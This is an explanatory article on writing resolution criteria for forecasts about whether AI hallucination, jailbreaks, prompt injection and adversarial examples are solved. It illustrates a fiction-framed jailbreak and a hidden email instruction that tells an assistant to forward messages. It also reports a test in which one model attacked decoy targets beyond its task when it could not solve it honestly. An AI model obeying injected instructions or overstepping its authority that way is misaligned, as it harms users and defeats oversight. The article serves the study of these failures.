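# Writing resolution criteria for forecasts about whether a persistent AI failure mode is solved

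## Forecast questions and the AI failures they ask about

A forecast question is about a future event. People answer it with probabilities, and someone settles it once the outcome is known. Forecasters have long used such questions for elections, wars and economic statistics. Since the early 2020s they have also used them for the shortcomings of artificial intelligence, such as whether language models would stop making up facts by a given year, or whether users would still be able to persuade a chatbot to break its safety rules. These questions have often been difficult to settle. "Solved" can mean several things, so a question's written rules, called its resolution criteria, must specify one meaning before anyone forecasts.

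The format is a remedy for vague prediction. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and that a forecaster whose predicted event hasn't happened can always say it almost did or eventually will. Tetlock and Mellers led the team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2013. Five research programmes put probabilities on more than 200 questions, on topics from oil prices to changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. Because the questions had definite answers, the organisers could score all the forecasts by one formula. The winning team's best methods were on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of daily forecasts.

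### From wording to score

Metaculus, a forecasting website, publishes unusually detailed rules, which make it a convenient model. Anyone with an account can propose a question, and volunteer moderators review the draft. Each question has three dates. Forecasting starts on the open date, and from then on the site strongly discourages changes to the wording because they could change the meaning of existing forecasts. Nobody can update a forecast after the close date. The resolution date is when the writer expects the answer to be known, and it is often only a guess. These dates don't set the period the question covers, so the writer has to state it in the text ("before January 1, 2040").

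A question's meaning depends mostly on its resolution criteria. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, because two people who read them carefully should expect to be scored on the same thing. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to define their terms, name an authoritative resolution source (the document or dataset that will supply the answer), think through edge cases, and provide a fallback in case the source stops publishing. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which runs a yearly contest with Metaculus, makes a vague question precise in steps. "Will Congress do a good job?" is useless. Asking whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on December 1, 2026 is much better. It is better still to specify that the rating will come from the first update to the *New York Times*'s tracker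 after that date.

Under its guidelines, Metaculus normally rejects a question if its staff would need more than about 15 minutes to resolve it. Staff can look up an approval rating well within that limit, but finding out how often a chatbot invents facts can take a research project. The writer of an AI question therefore usually has to rely on a test that somebody else has already promised to run, or hope that somebody will run one.

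The resolver is whoever applies the criteria and declares the outcome. On Metaculus this is normally the staff, although the site assigns some of its most important questions to a named person or panel. Language models can also act as resolvers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses them both to write questions and to resolve them.

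Questions can resolve in several ways. A binary question resolves yes or no. A numeric question resolves to a value. For example, a Metaculus question about average weekly US jobless claims for July 2021 resolved to 395 thousand. A date question resolves to a day, or to "later than the range allowed", as happened when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster had not made its first flight by March 29, 2022. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the state of the world is unclear, for example because news reports conflict. It annuls a question when the world is clear enough but the wording doesn't cover what happened, or rests on an assumption that turned out false. Forecasts don't count in either case. Annulment is the greater danger for questions about AI failures, because everyone may agree that models make fewer mistakes than before but still make some, and the wording may not settle whether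 that counts as a yes.

Finally, the platform computes a score from the forecast and the outcome. Serious platforms choose a formula that gives forecasters their best average score when they report what they believe.

### Platforms, markets and bets

On Metaculus, people submit probabilities directly, and the site combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Its tournaments divide a fixed pool of prize money according to accuracy. Some contests also pay for questions. Astral Codex Ten, for example, offered its ten best question contributors between $150 and $700 each.

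A prediction market gets its probabilities from trading. People buy shares in an outcome when they think the price is too low and sell when they think it is too high. On Polymarket and Kalshi, they trade with real money. A typical contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents is roughly a forecast of 30%. Manifold uses play money, and almost anyone can open a market there on almost anything. The market's creator usually decides the outcome, though Manifold's moderators can step in if the creator stops responding. Manifold has so many questions about AI failures, with such varied wording, because it is this open.

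Private bets are the simplest arrangement. Two people agree on a claim, a stake and a date, and perhaps on a third person to judge. No moderator reviews the terms first, so they can stay ambiguous until one side asks to be paid.

On Metaculus, a loosely worded criterion wastes forecasters' effort and makes their forecasts harder to interpret. In a real-money market, someone who read the terms reasonably can lose money because of the same wording, and the losing side has a motive to argue for the other reading.

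### Four failures without an end date

Much of the forecasting about AI reliability concerns four failure modes, that is, recurring ways in which AI systems go wrong.

Hallucination is false content that a model states as fact. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), company researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and got three different titles, all wrong. They also asked for Kalai's birthday and got three wrong dates.

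A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it not to do. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a poison when asked directly, but give the instructions when the user asks for a scene in a novel where a chemist explains the recipe to an apprentice.

Prompt injection works through material that the model reads on a user's behalf. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a line, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the last ten messages to a certain address. The injection succeeds if the assistant obeys. Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get around the developer's rules, a prompt injection is an attack on the user by an outsider.

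An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often very slightly, so that a model misjudges it. In 2014, Google researchers took a photograph of a panda that an image classifier had labelled correctly and added noise too faint for a person to notice. The classifier then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains in its introduction to the subject that even sophisticated systems fail on inputs that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that people cannot always predict which inputs will look different to the model. Nobody can therefore list every dangerous input and check each one.

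These failures have persisted even though each has become rarer in the forms that developers know about. A developer who trains a model to refuse one phrasing of a forbidden request may find that users succeed with another, and prompt injection became a serious practical problem only when companies gave models web pages to read and tools to act with. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models but that the problem remained. It also noted that some models get nearly everything right on simple factual tests, while models still make errors on harder tests and in everyday use. A failure can therefore be effectively eliminated on one test and still occur outside it, so there is no single date on which it ends.

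### The clairvoyance test

Question writers can check their wording by imagining someone who knows every fact about the future. The wording is good enough if that person could settle the question at once, without asking what was meant. Metaculus' guidelines call this "Phil Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test". Tetlock did much to make it known among forecasters, but it is older than forecasting tournaments and comes from decision analysis, the applied study of how to choose under uncertainty. Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor, coined that field's name, as INFORMS's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026) recounts. Howard's *Decision Analysis* (1988) presents the check as the "clarity test", a way to make sure that "we know what we are talking about".

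In *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, McNamee and Celona (2008) add the condition that the clairvoyant, who can answer any question accurately, has no particular expertise and no analytical ability. Asked about a company's production costs in 2010, the clairvoyant can read a number from the 2010 annual report, but first has to know whether the costs are in today's dollars or 2010 dollars, and whether they include depreciation and fixed costs. Each question the clairvoyant has to ask identifies a detail the writer left out, which a clairvoyant with good judgment would have filled in without comment. McNamee and Celona call the test "surprisingly difficult to pass".

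Now hand over "Will hallucinations be fixed by 2025?" The clairvoyant has seen every conversation that every model will hold before the deadline, and every test result. Among them is a comparison that OpenAI published of two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong answers | 75% | 26% |
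| No answer given | 1% | 52% |

The newer model's share of right answers is no higher than the older one's, but its share of wrong answers is about two thirds lower, mainly because it abstains (declines to answer) where the older model guessed. Abstaining half the time could count as progress toward a fix or as a new defect replacing the old one. Even a clairvoyant who knew these figures would need a definition of "fixed" to resolve the question.

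*Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, a real Manifold market about large language models (LLMs), came close to this wording. Its creator promised to evaluate at the end of the year whether the problem had been fixed or still existed. A clairvoyant could settle the question, taken literally, by looking ahead to see how the creator ruled. But traders would then be forecasting one person's judgment, and the state of the technology would matter only as far as it influenced that person. One commenter on the market raised this difficulty early, writing, "There's not going to be a clear moment in which everyone agrees".

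Event questions do have such a moment. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) opened on February 27 and drew 393 forecasters. It was due to close on November 29, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August and Metaculus resolved the question yes on August 8. The clairvoyant needs only OpenAI's announcements to answer the question. An odd product name could have caused some trouble, but the company would choose and publish the name, and no one would have to measure anything.

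The GPT-5 question achieved that clarity by leaving out nearly everything people want to know about GPT-5, including how often it is wrong. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. In his account, the questions that resolve with absolute clarity tend to be about small things, and the large ones that policymakers care about cannot be used in a tournament as they stand. He proposes asking clusters of small questions whose answers each shift the odds on the large one a little. Metaculus lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" among the questions that do not easily pass the test, and similarly recommends replacing such questions with several specific propositions.

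A question needs to pass the clairvoyance test, but it can pass and still not measure what it was meant to. The forum post *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the criteria also required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. A clairvoyant could have resolved the question easily, but forecasters who cared only about the launch also had to predict whether the Department would confirm it. Any test score used as a proxy for "hallucination" carries the same risk.

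### The parts of a question about an AI failure

A clairvoyant's clarifying questions about hallucinations fall into six groups. Their order matters because a percentage means little until the writer has decided what to count and in which system.

1. The failure. Does every factual error count, or only a confident one? What about a faulty summary of a document that the user supplied?
2. The system tested. This could be a bare model or a product with web search attached, and one system might be enough or all the leading ones might have to qualify.
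3. The threshold, meaning the measured level at which the failure counts as solved: never, once in a thousand answers, or less often than a human expert. For jailbreaks, prompt injection and adversarial examples, the writer must also state who is attacking, with what access and how much effort, since a system that withstands an idle user may fall to a determined specialist.
4. The measure. Some test has to produce the number, and it has to exist, and still be informative, when the question comes due.
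5. The decider. Someone must apply the criteria, including to cases that the writer did not foresee.
6. The score. If the criteria break down, the resolver can annul the question or score everyone on one of the competing readings, and forecasters who understood the words differently will fare differently under each choice.

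## Defining the failure and the system being tested

About 700 people traded on Manifold's "fixed problem" market for 2025, which was priced at 8% that November. The only resolution criterion was the creator's judgment at the end of the year, so traders argued in the comments about what "fixed" meant.

One reading was that a 95% or 99% reduction in hallucinations would be enough for a yes. Another was that the answer had to be no if anyone could copy in a single prompt that still produced a hallucination. A system can easily meet the first standard and fail the second. Suppose a chatbot gives false answers to 10% of factual questions, and its developer cuts that rate by 99%, to one in 1,000. If the chatbot answers a million such questions a day, it still gives about 1,000 false answers daily, and a trader who wants a no has to find only one of them.

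Commenters also asked what sort of system could earn a yes. On one view, a chatbot that looks things up with a search engine would count, but an AI not built on a language model would not, because the title is about LLMs. Under that exclusion, someone who expected a technology that doesn't invent facts to replace language models should have bet on no.

A successor market resolves yes if the problem is fixed by the end of 2028. A clarification in May 2025 made the whole product, rather than the language model alone, the system to be judged. This should make a yes easier to reach, since a search tool can correct errors that the model would make from memory. But the price fell from 58% in November 2024, before the clarification, to 40% in February 2026. Traders may have lost confidence in the technology, or they may have started to read "fixed" more strictly as better models kept making mistakes.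 Some may have assumed all along that the market was about products. The two prices don't show which of these explanations apply, because the wording never defined a hallucination or specified how few would count as "fixed".

### What counts as a hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it described a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers who worked on summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document didn't support, even if the passage was true. Once people began asking chatbots questions with no document attached, the word came to cover false claims about the world as well.

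Whether an answer is faithful to its source is a separate question from whether it is true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, gives the example of a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the document says the games were held and the model answers Paris, the location is correct, but the answer is a hallucination because it misreports the document. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on AI hallucinations, opens with the opposite case. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Because the claim had a source, a test that only compared answers with their sources could have passed it.

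In its 2025 work on the causes of hallucination, OpenAI defines a hallucination as an answer that a model gives confidently but that isn't true. The accompanying paper mentions another common definition, a statement that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. The choice doesn't affect the paper's mathematics, because OpenAI assumes that the training data contain only valid statements, and a false claim can't be grounded in those. But real training data contain errors and go out of date, so the writer of a forecast question about systems trained on real data has to choose between the two definitions.

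Bang and colleagues argue for strictly separating "factuality" from "hallucination". They use "factuality" for whether an answer is correct, and "hallucination" only for an answer that conflicts with what the model learned in training or with the text it was given. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, but by December 2024 the correct answer is Paris. The model has made a factual error, but it hasn't hallucinated, because its answer matches what it learned. The distinction matters in practice because declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's invented answers without giving it more knowledge, which access to current information would do.

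This distinction is useful in research but hard to apply in a forecast. Developers rarely publish their training data, so a resolver usually can't check whether a false statement was in it. Bang and colleagues get around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume nearly every advanced model has trained on, and by asking about things that don't exist, such as an imaginary Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Definitions based on training data can also differ so much from ordinary usage that a true statement counts as a hallucination, which few forecasters would expect. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), a correct fact can be a "finetuning hallucination" if the model learned it in its initial training and it was absent from the smaller dataset used to adapt the model later.

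Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, took a narrower approach in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), which asks readers to answer about 30 questions with probabilities and ranges. One of the questions appears on Manifold as *SOTA AI systems still regularly "hallucinate" incorrect solutions to problems*, where "SOTA" means state of the art. The question's text limits hallucination to content "completely detached from reality", such as a citation to a book that doesn't exist, and excludes ordinary mistakes. The title suggests a much broader definition, since most incorrect solutions are ordinary mistakes, so a trader who read only the title could forecast the wrong thing.

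In the same question, "regularly" means often enough that "it matters". Carlini would rely on good hallucination benchmarks if they existed, and otherwise mainly on whether researchers as a whole thought the problem persisted. The Manifold copy had only six traders, who gave the problem a 61% chance of remaining on January 1, 2027, and a 42% chance of remaining on January 1, 2030.

*AI honesty #1*, another Manifold market, asks whether by 2027 there will be AI that "doesn't hallucinate random nonsense". Its creator meant two kinds of nonsense: ridiculous statements that come from nowhere, and blatant errors about the conversation, such as telling users they said something they never said. When a trader objected that people hallucinate all the time, the reply was that people are often wrong but the question isn't about being wrong. Another trader asked what the threshold for "totally ridiculous"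 was, but the market's text doesn't set one. The market resolves yes if the creator's impression is that models basically no longer produce such nonsense, or if models score very well on a reasonable benchmark.

OpenAI's paper, by contrast, is about *plausible* falsehoods, such as a chatbot inventing a believable title for a real researcher's dissertation. That error isn't ridiculous, so it may not be the kind of nonsense that *AI honesty #1* is about. If a model stopped producing absurdities but kept inventing believable citations, the market might still resolve yes, even though readers would find the remaining errors harder to notice.

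Users also sometimes want the system to invent things. In a Fortune (2023) article on whether hallucinations could be fixed, an executive of the AI writing company Jasper described customers who were pleased that the software came up with angles they would never have thought of. A question writer can exclude such output by counting only statements that the system presents as fact.

### Three errors under five definitions

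Suppose a chatbot makes three errors. It confidently cites a book that doesn't exist when asked for a source. It adds expenses of $17 and $28 and reports a total of $43 instead of $45. When asked in December 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo instead of Paris.

| Definition of a hallucination | Invented book | Wrong total | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up content, detached from reality | Yes | No | No |
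| A confident answer that isn't true | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conflict with the training data or the prompt | Yes | Arguably | No |
| A claim that a supplied document doesn't support | Yes, unless the document cites the book | Yes, if the document gives both expenses | No, if the document is from 2023 and names Tokyo |
| Ridiculous, or blatantly wrong about the conversation | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not |

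The definitions come closest to agreeing on the invented book. The arithmetic slip is harder to classify, because the model hasn't made up a fact about the world, but its answer conflicts with the numbers it was given. In a similar case from OpenAI's paper, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials the model answered 2 or 3. The paper presents this as an "intrinsic" hallucination, meaning one that contradicts the user's prompt. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the research, also includes logical fallacies as a category, alongside factual errors and unfaithfulness to a source. Under Carlini's definition, however, a miscount is a mistake and not a hallucination.

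Liu and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for cases where the system has a wrong picture of the world. They exclude bad planning and cases where a model may know it is uncertain but has learned to sound sure. The second exclusion fits poorly with OpenAI's account, in which models keep hallucinating largely because tests reward confident guesses. It would also be very hard to apply to a forecast, because a resolver who reads a false birthday in a transcript can't tell whether the model was mistaken or bluffing. Liu and colleagues' formal definition is easier to use, because it counts an output as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by the chosen standard of truth.

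Whether outdated answers count as failures can make a large difference to a measured failure rate. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, put ordinary voters' questions about ten US states to six AI models. They compared the answers with official sources and coded outdated answers separately from other inaccuracies. Of the 900 answers in English, 6% were outdated and another 6% inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, twice gave the date of the election as November 4, a day late. Counting every false answer as a hallucination gives a rate of 12%. Excluding outdated answers that match the training data or a retrieved page could lower the rate to as little as 6%. Nobody can calculate a rate in Carlini's sense from these figures, because the study's "inaccurate" category combines invented requirements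 with ordinary contradictions of the official rules.

A further 16% of the English answers were essentially correct but unclear or missing something a voter needed, such as a deadline. Few definitions of hallucination would cover these omissions, although they could keep someone from voting. A forecast about hallucination is therefore different from one about unreliable answers, and a question writer who cares about unreliable answers should ask about them directly.

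Liu and colleagues offer a useful way to make a definition precise. In their analysis, every definition of hallucination takes a position on three matters, usually without stating it:

- what counts as true, such as a document, a database or the current facts of the world;
- what information the system can see when it answers;
- what prevails when sources disagree.

They illustrate the last point with Sherlock Holmes. A user supplies a passage saying Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That reply is a hallucination if the passage counts as the truth, but correct if the real world does. For a forecasting question about voting information, the writer could state that the election office's rules on the day of the test count as the truth and override anything the chatbot found elsewhere. The writer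 also has to decide how to treat hedged answers, since "the deadline is October 5" and "the deadline is probably October 5" are different claims.

### Where the system ends

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. The product people use may add standing instructions from the developer, a search engine, a calculator, and filters that check the answer before anyone reads it. The system boundary is the question's statement of which of these parts are being tested. The information available to the system when it answers depends on this boundary.

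The chatbots that gave OpenAI's researchers a wrong dissertation title were not searching the web, so their answers are good evidence of what models do from memory. A product that could search might have found the right title. In Carlini's forecasting questions, an "AI system" can use the internet, run programs and work with a calculator, as long as no human helps it. Under this definition, a calculator could prevent an arithmetic error and a search could correct a factual one, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

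A system may not use a tool it has access to. Anthropic says its chatbot Claude doesn't automatically know about events after its training data end, but can find current information when web search is on. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, the company therefore tested whether questions about elections led Claude to search, using more than 200 prompts with three variations of each. A forecasting question about "Claude with web search" should specify whether the tester must make the system search or let it decide.

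Companies also add information in the product itself. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, ChatGPT would display voting and registration details from the organisation Democracy Works when Americans asked about those topics. Someone who tests the underlying model through other software might not see those details.

Researchers nonetheless often test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send questions to a model and collect the answers without going through the company's website or app. Automation makes large tests practical, but the system tested may differ from the one the public uses. The study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue used APIs for five of its six models, with web search on. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that an API may lack the consumer product's instructions, content filters and election safeguards,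 so voters may see different answers. They had to question Meta's chatbot by hand because Meta offered no similar API, and they don't treat its results as directly comparable with the others.

### The dispute over voting answers

A dispute over this boundary followed a much larger test that autumn. Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, commissioned a study of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers nearly 152,000 answers about 63 closely fought races. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions verbatim as prompts, to reflect what voters really ask.

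In an October sample, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. A forecast question could be resolved using either figure, but the first measures how often the chatbots are wrong, while the second measures how often they are wrong in a way that could do harm. The rates varied widely by service, with Claude's answers on voting wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

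McQue (2026) covered the findings for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the exchange that followed. Anthropic pointed out that the researchers had done part of their work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

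Comparing the API with the website is the right response to the objection, because if both produce similar errors, the missing safeguards can't explain much of Claude's high rate. But the comparison was internal, and a forecaster would want to see how many questions it covered and how close the two error rates were. Suppose a market depended on whether Claude would give wrong voting information in fewer than 20% of answers. A rate of one in three is far enough above that threshold that only a large difference between the API and the website would change the outcome. If the threshold were 30%, a modest difference might be enough, and the question writer would have to specify which of the two counted.

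When election officials and AI researchers tested chatbots before the 2024 primaries, Meta called the results "meaningless" because the test didn't mirror how people normally use a chatbot, Fortune (2024) reported. A company whose product does badly can usually point to some difference between the test and ordinary use. Resolution criteria can address this objection in advance by naming the website or app as the system being tested, or by stating that API results count. The title of Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) allows for either a product or an API.

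Criteria that name an app need a test date too, because the company can change the app at any time. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic had recently updated Claude's default instructions on its website to improve its responses to people who asked for voting advice. Such a change can alter answers even when the model stays the same, so two people who test "Claude" a month apart may be testing different systems.

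### Which model has to pass

Neither "LLM hallucinations" nor "AI" tells a resolver whether one good system is enough. The results for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue show how much depends on this. These are the shares of English answers that were accurate, specific and complete:

| Model | Accurate and complete |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% |
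| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% |
| All six together | 71% |

A question with an 85% threshold would have resolved yes if it applied to the best model, and no if it applied to the average or to each of the six models. The researchers asked each model each question only once and describe the differences as indicative, but the gap between 89% and 61% is large. They tested the models that people get by default without paying, such as Sonnet 4.6. That choice suits a question about what ordinary voters encounter. For a question about whether the technology can avoid these errors, the best available system would be the natural choice, whatever it costs.

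If the question tests only the system with the best score, a very cautious system could come first on a hallucination test while being nearly useless. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, as OpenAI's paper notes. (How to score such abstentions is part of setting the threshold.) A trader in *AI honesty #1* raised a more realistic case, in which one model avoids hallucination by keeping to documents it has retrieved and does very well on a benchmark, while other widely used models still make things up. The creator answered that this would resolve yes only if the model were also state of the art, perhaps after allowing for its scale, and not if it were "only good at not hallucinating".

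This rule is sensible because it ties the forecast to systems that people would want to use. But it needs a measure of general ability, and the creator didn't name one. A model could be the best at programming but behind its rivals at answering questions. The same configuration also has to both qualify as state of the art and pass the hallucination test. Otherwise a developer could use a version that answers freely for the first and one that seldom answers for the second.

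## How much improvement counts as solved

A question that defines the failure and names the system still needs a threshold. Several well-known predictions about hallucination gave a date but no threshold. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the startup Inflection AI, predicted on X that language models' hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied "Bet?", and Gary Marcus, a scientist who writes about AI, had already offered to bet $25,000. According to Marcus, whom Crovitz quotes in *AI gets accurate*, Suleyman then defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still gets things wrong 20% of the time. Marcus objected that companies supplying news, biography or medical information can't make things up that often. If the two had bet on the original wording, they might not have discovered this disagreement until it was time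 to settle the bet.

In June 2023, a professor in Delhi asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about hallucinated recipes. Altman said he thought OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", which puts the deadline between December 2024 and June 2025 (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*). Nobody can score "much, much better" without a measure and a starting point. Altman also said that by then "we won't still talk about these". Taken literally, that prediction failed, because OpenAI researchers wrote in September 2025 that hallucinations "continue to plague the field".

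Raza Habib, co-founder of the London startup Humanloop, set a shorter deadline. Asked at a Fortune conference in April 2024 how long a solution would take, he said, "Within a year." His optimism rested on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a calibrated model is 75% confident in each of 100 answers, about 75 of them are correct. Habib said that models are surprisingly well calibrated until the last stage of training, when developers train them on human preferences and undo the calibration. Developers would therefore only have to preserve the calibration a model already had.

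Habib's forecast failed if it is scored as a claim about calibration. In late 2024 OpenAI found that all four models it tested overstated their confidence. In April 2025, as Habib's year ran out, it released o4-mini, which guessed on nearly every SimpleQA question and was usually wrong. But Fortune's headline used the word "solvable", which could mean merely that someone would know within a year how to solve hallucinations. Habib also thought AI tools could be useful without a solution, as search engines are when they return a list of links instead of one answer.

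Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the opposite prediction to O'Brien: "This isn't fixable." Bender thinks that language models only ever make things up and that some of the results happen to be correct. The prediction has no date, and if "fixable" means that errors stop entirely, any error made today supports it. Bender accepted that developers might tune models to be right more often, but expected the remaining errors to be obscure ones that readers are less likely to notice. A model that errs in 5% of its answers would meet Suleyman's 20% standard without contradicting Bender's prediction.

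### Scoring the 20% prediction

Under the 20% reading, Suleyman was right about everyday use of OpenAI's models and wrong about hard questions. AIgazine summarises results from the GPT-5.2 system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model. On prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5 Thinking made incorrect claims about 1.1% of the time, and 7.3% of its responses contained at least one major error. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the figures were 0.8% and 5.8%. On SimpleQA, even the cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% of questions. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly on its difficult questions.

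The deadline is ambiguous too. If "by 2025" meant the start of that year, GPT-5 came too late to count, and a resolver would have to judge models such as GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) reports that GPT-4o answered fewer than 40% of the SimpleQA test's questions correctly. That figure is a poor guide to everyday errors, because OpenAI required most of the questions to be ones that either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly.

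Later documents don't necessarily supply a better number. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer errors than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in normal use. A resolver can therefore use them to compare the two models, but not to determine whether ordinary users see errors less than 20% of the time.

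Whether a model meets a threshold depends on the unit measured as well as the test. About 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, but 5.8% of its responses contained a major error, so a 5% threshold would resolve yes if applied to claims and no if applied to responses. Some gap is expected because one response can contain many claims. If a response makes ten claims, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 7.7%.

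### No failures at all

Bender's claim implies the strictest possible standard, that the failure never happens. This standard suits failures so harmful that even one is unacceptable. It makes a question easy to resolve as "no", since one verified example is enough, but much harder to resolve as "yes", because no finite test can rule out a failure on the next prompt.

Researchers disagree about whether zero is even attainable. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* analyses base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text and have had no further training. The argument turns such a model into a sorter. Given a mixture of half valid statements and half errors, the sorter labels a statement valid if the model assigns it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that, apart from correction terms that are usually small:

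error rate when generating text ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting statements

If a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it will produce false ones. For facts like these, which follow no pattern, the paper's rule of thumb is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will seldom get Einstein's wrong, because that date appears many times. This fits Bender's expectation that the remaining errors will be obscure.

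One of the correction terms measures miscalibration, so the bound doesn't necessarily require a badly calibrated model to make errors. OpenAI's researchers therefore reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, so zero errors is possible in principle, but it is too limited to serve as a general chatbot. Whether a useful system can also reach zero errors remains an open question.

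### What a clean test can establish

Testing can show that a failure is rare. If a model fails at rate p on questions drawn at random from a large collection, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures occur, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

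A hundred trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 trials if one failure turns up. The trials also have to be independent. Someone who puts 30 questions to a model 100 times each has run 3,000 trials but learned mostly about those 30 questions.

A test that allows no failures will often reject a model that meets the standard. A model whose true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of answering 3,000 questions without a failure. If the test instead had 20,000 questions and allowed up to 12 failures, the same model would pass about four times in five, and passing would be equally strong evidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Criteria that allow a few failures in a large test are therefore fairer than criteria that allow none in a small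 one, though they cost more to apply.

The bound covers only the kind of question in the test. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planted decoy targets around very difficult hacking exercises, to find out whether the model would attack the decoys when it couldn't solve the exercise honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted substantial attacks on them 55.4% of the time at its highest effort setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI nonetheless warns that the zero does not establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority in real-world settings. (When someone is deliberately trying to cause the failure, random sampling is the wrong model altogether.)

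### A rate, a multiple or a human

A question can ask whether the failure rate is below a stated threshold, such as Suleyman's 20%, which avoids having to prove that the rate is zero. The threshold can reflect how much harm errors would do. A 20% error rate might be tolerable in film trivia but disastrous in drug doses. The threshold is meaningless, however, unless the question also specifies a test and a unit, as the GPT-5 figures show.

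Altman's "much, much better" compares a future system with a present one. A writer can make such a comparison precise by requiring the error rate to fall to a fraction of an earlier model's, as in the Metaculus question about a model that hallucinates five times less. Forecasters then don't have to agree on an acceptable level of error, and if both models take the same test, its difficulty affects both. But a multiple asks for very different things on different tests:

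| | Hard test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model's error rate | 40% | 3% |
| Error rate after a fivefold cut | 8% | 0.6% |
| Errors removed per 1,000 questions | 320 | 24 |

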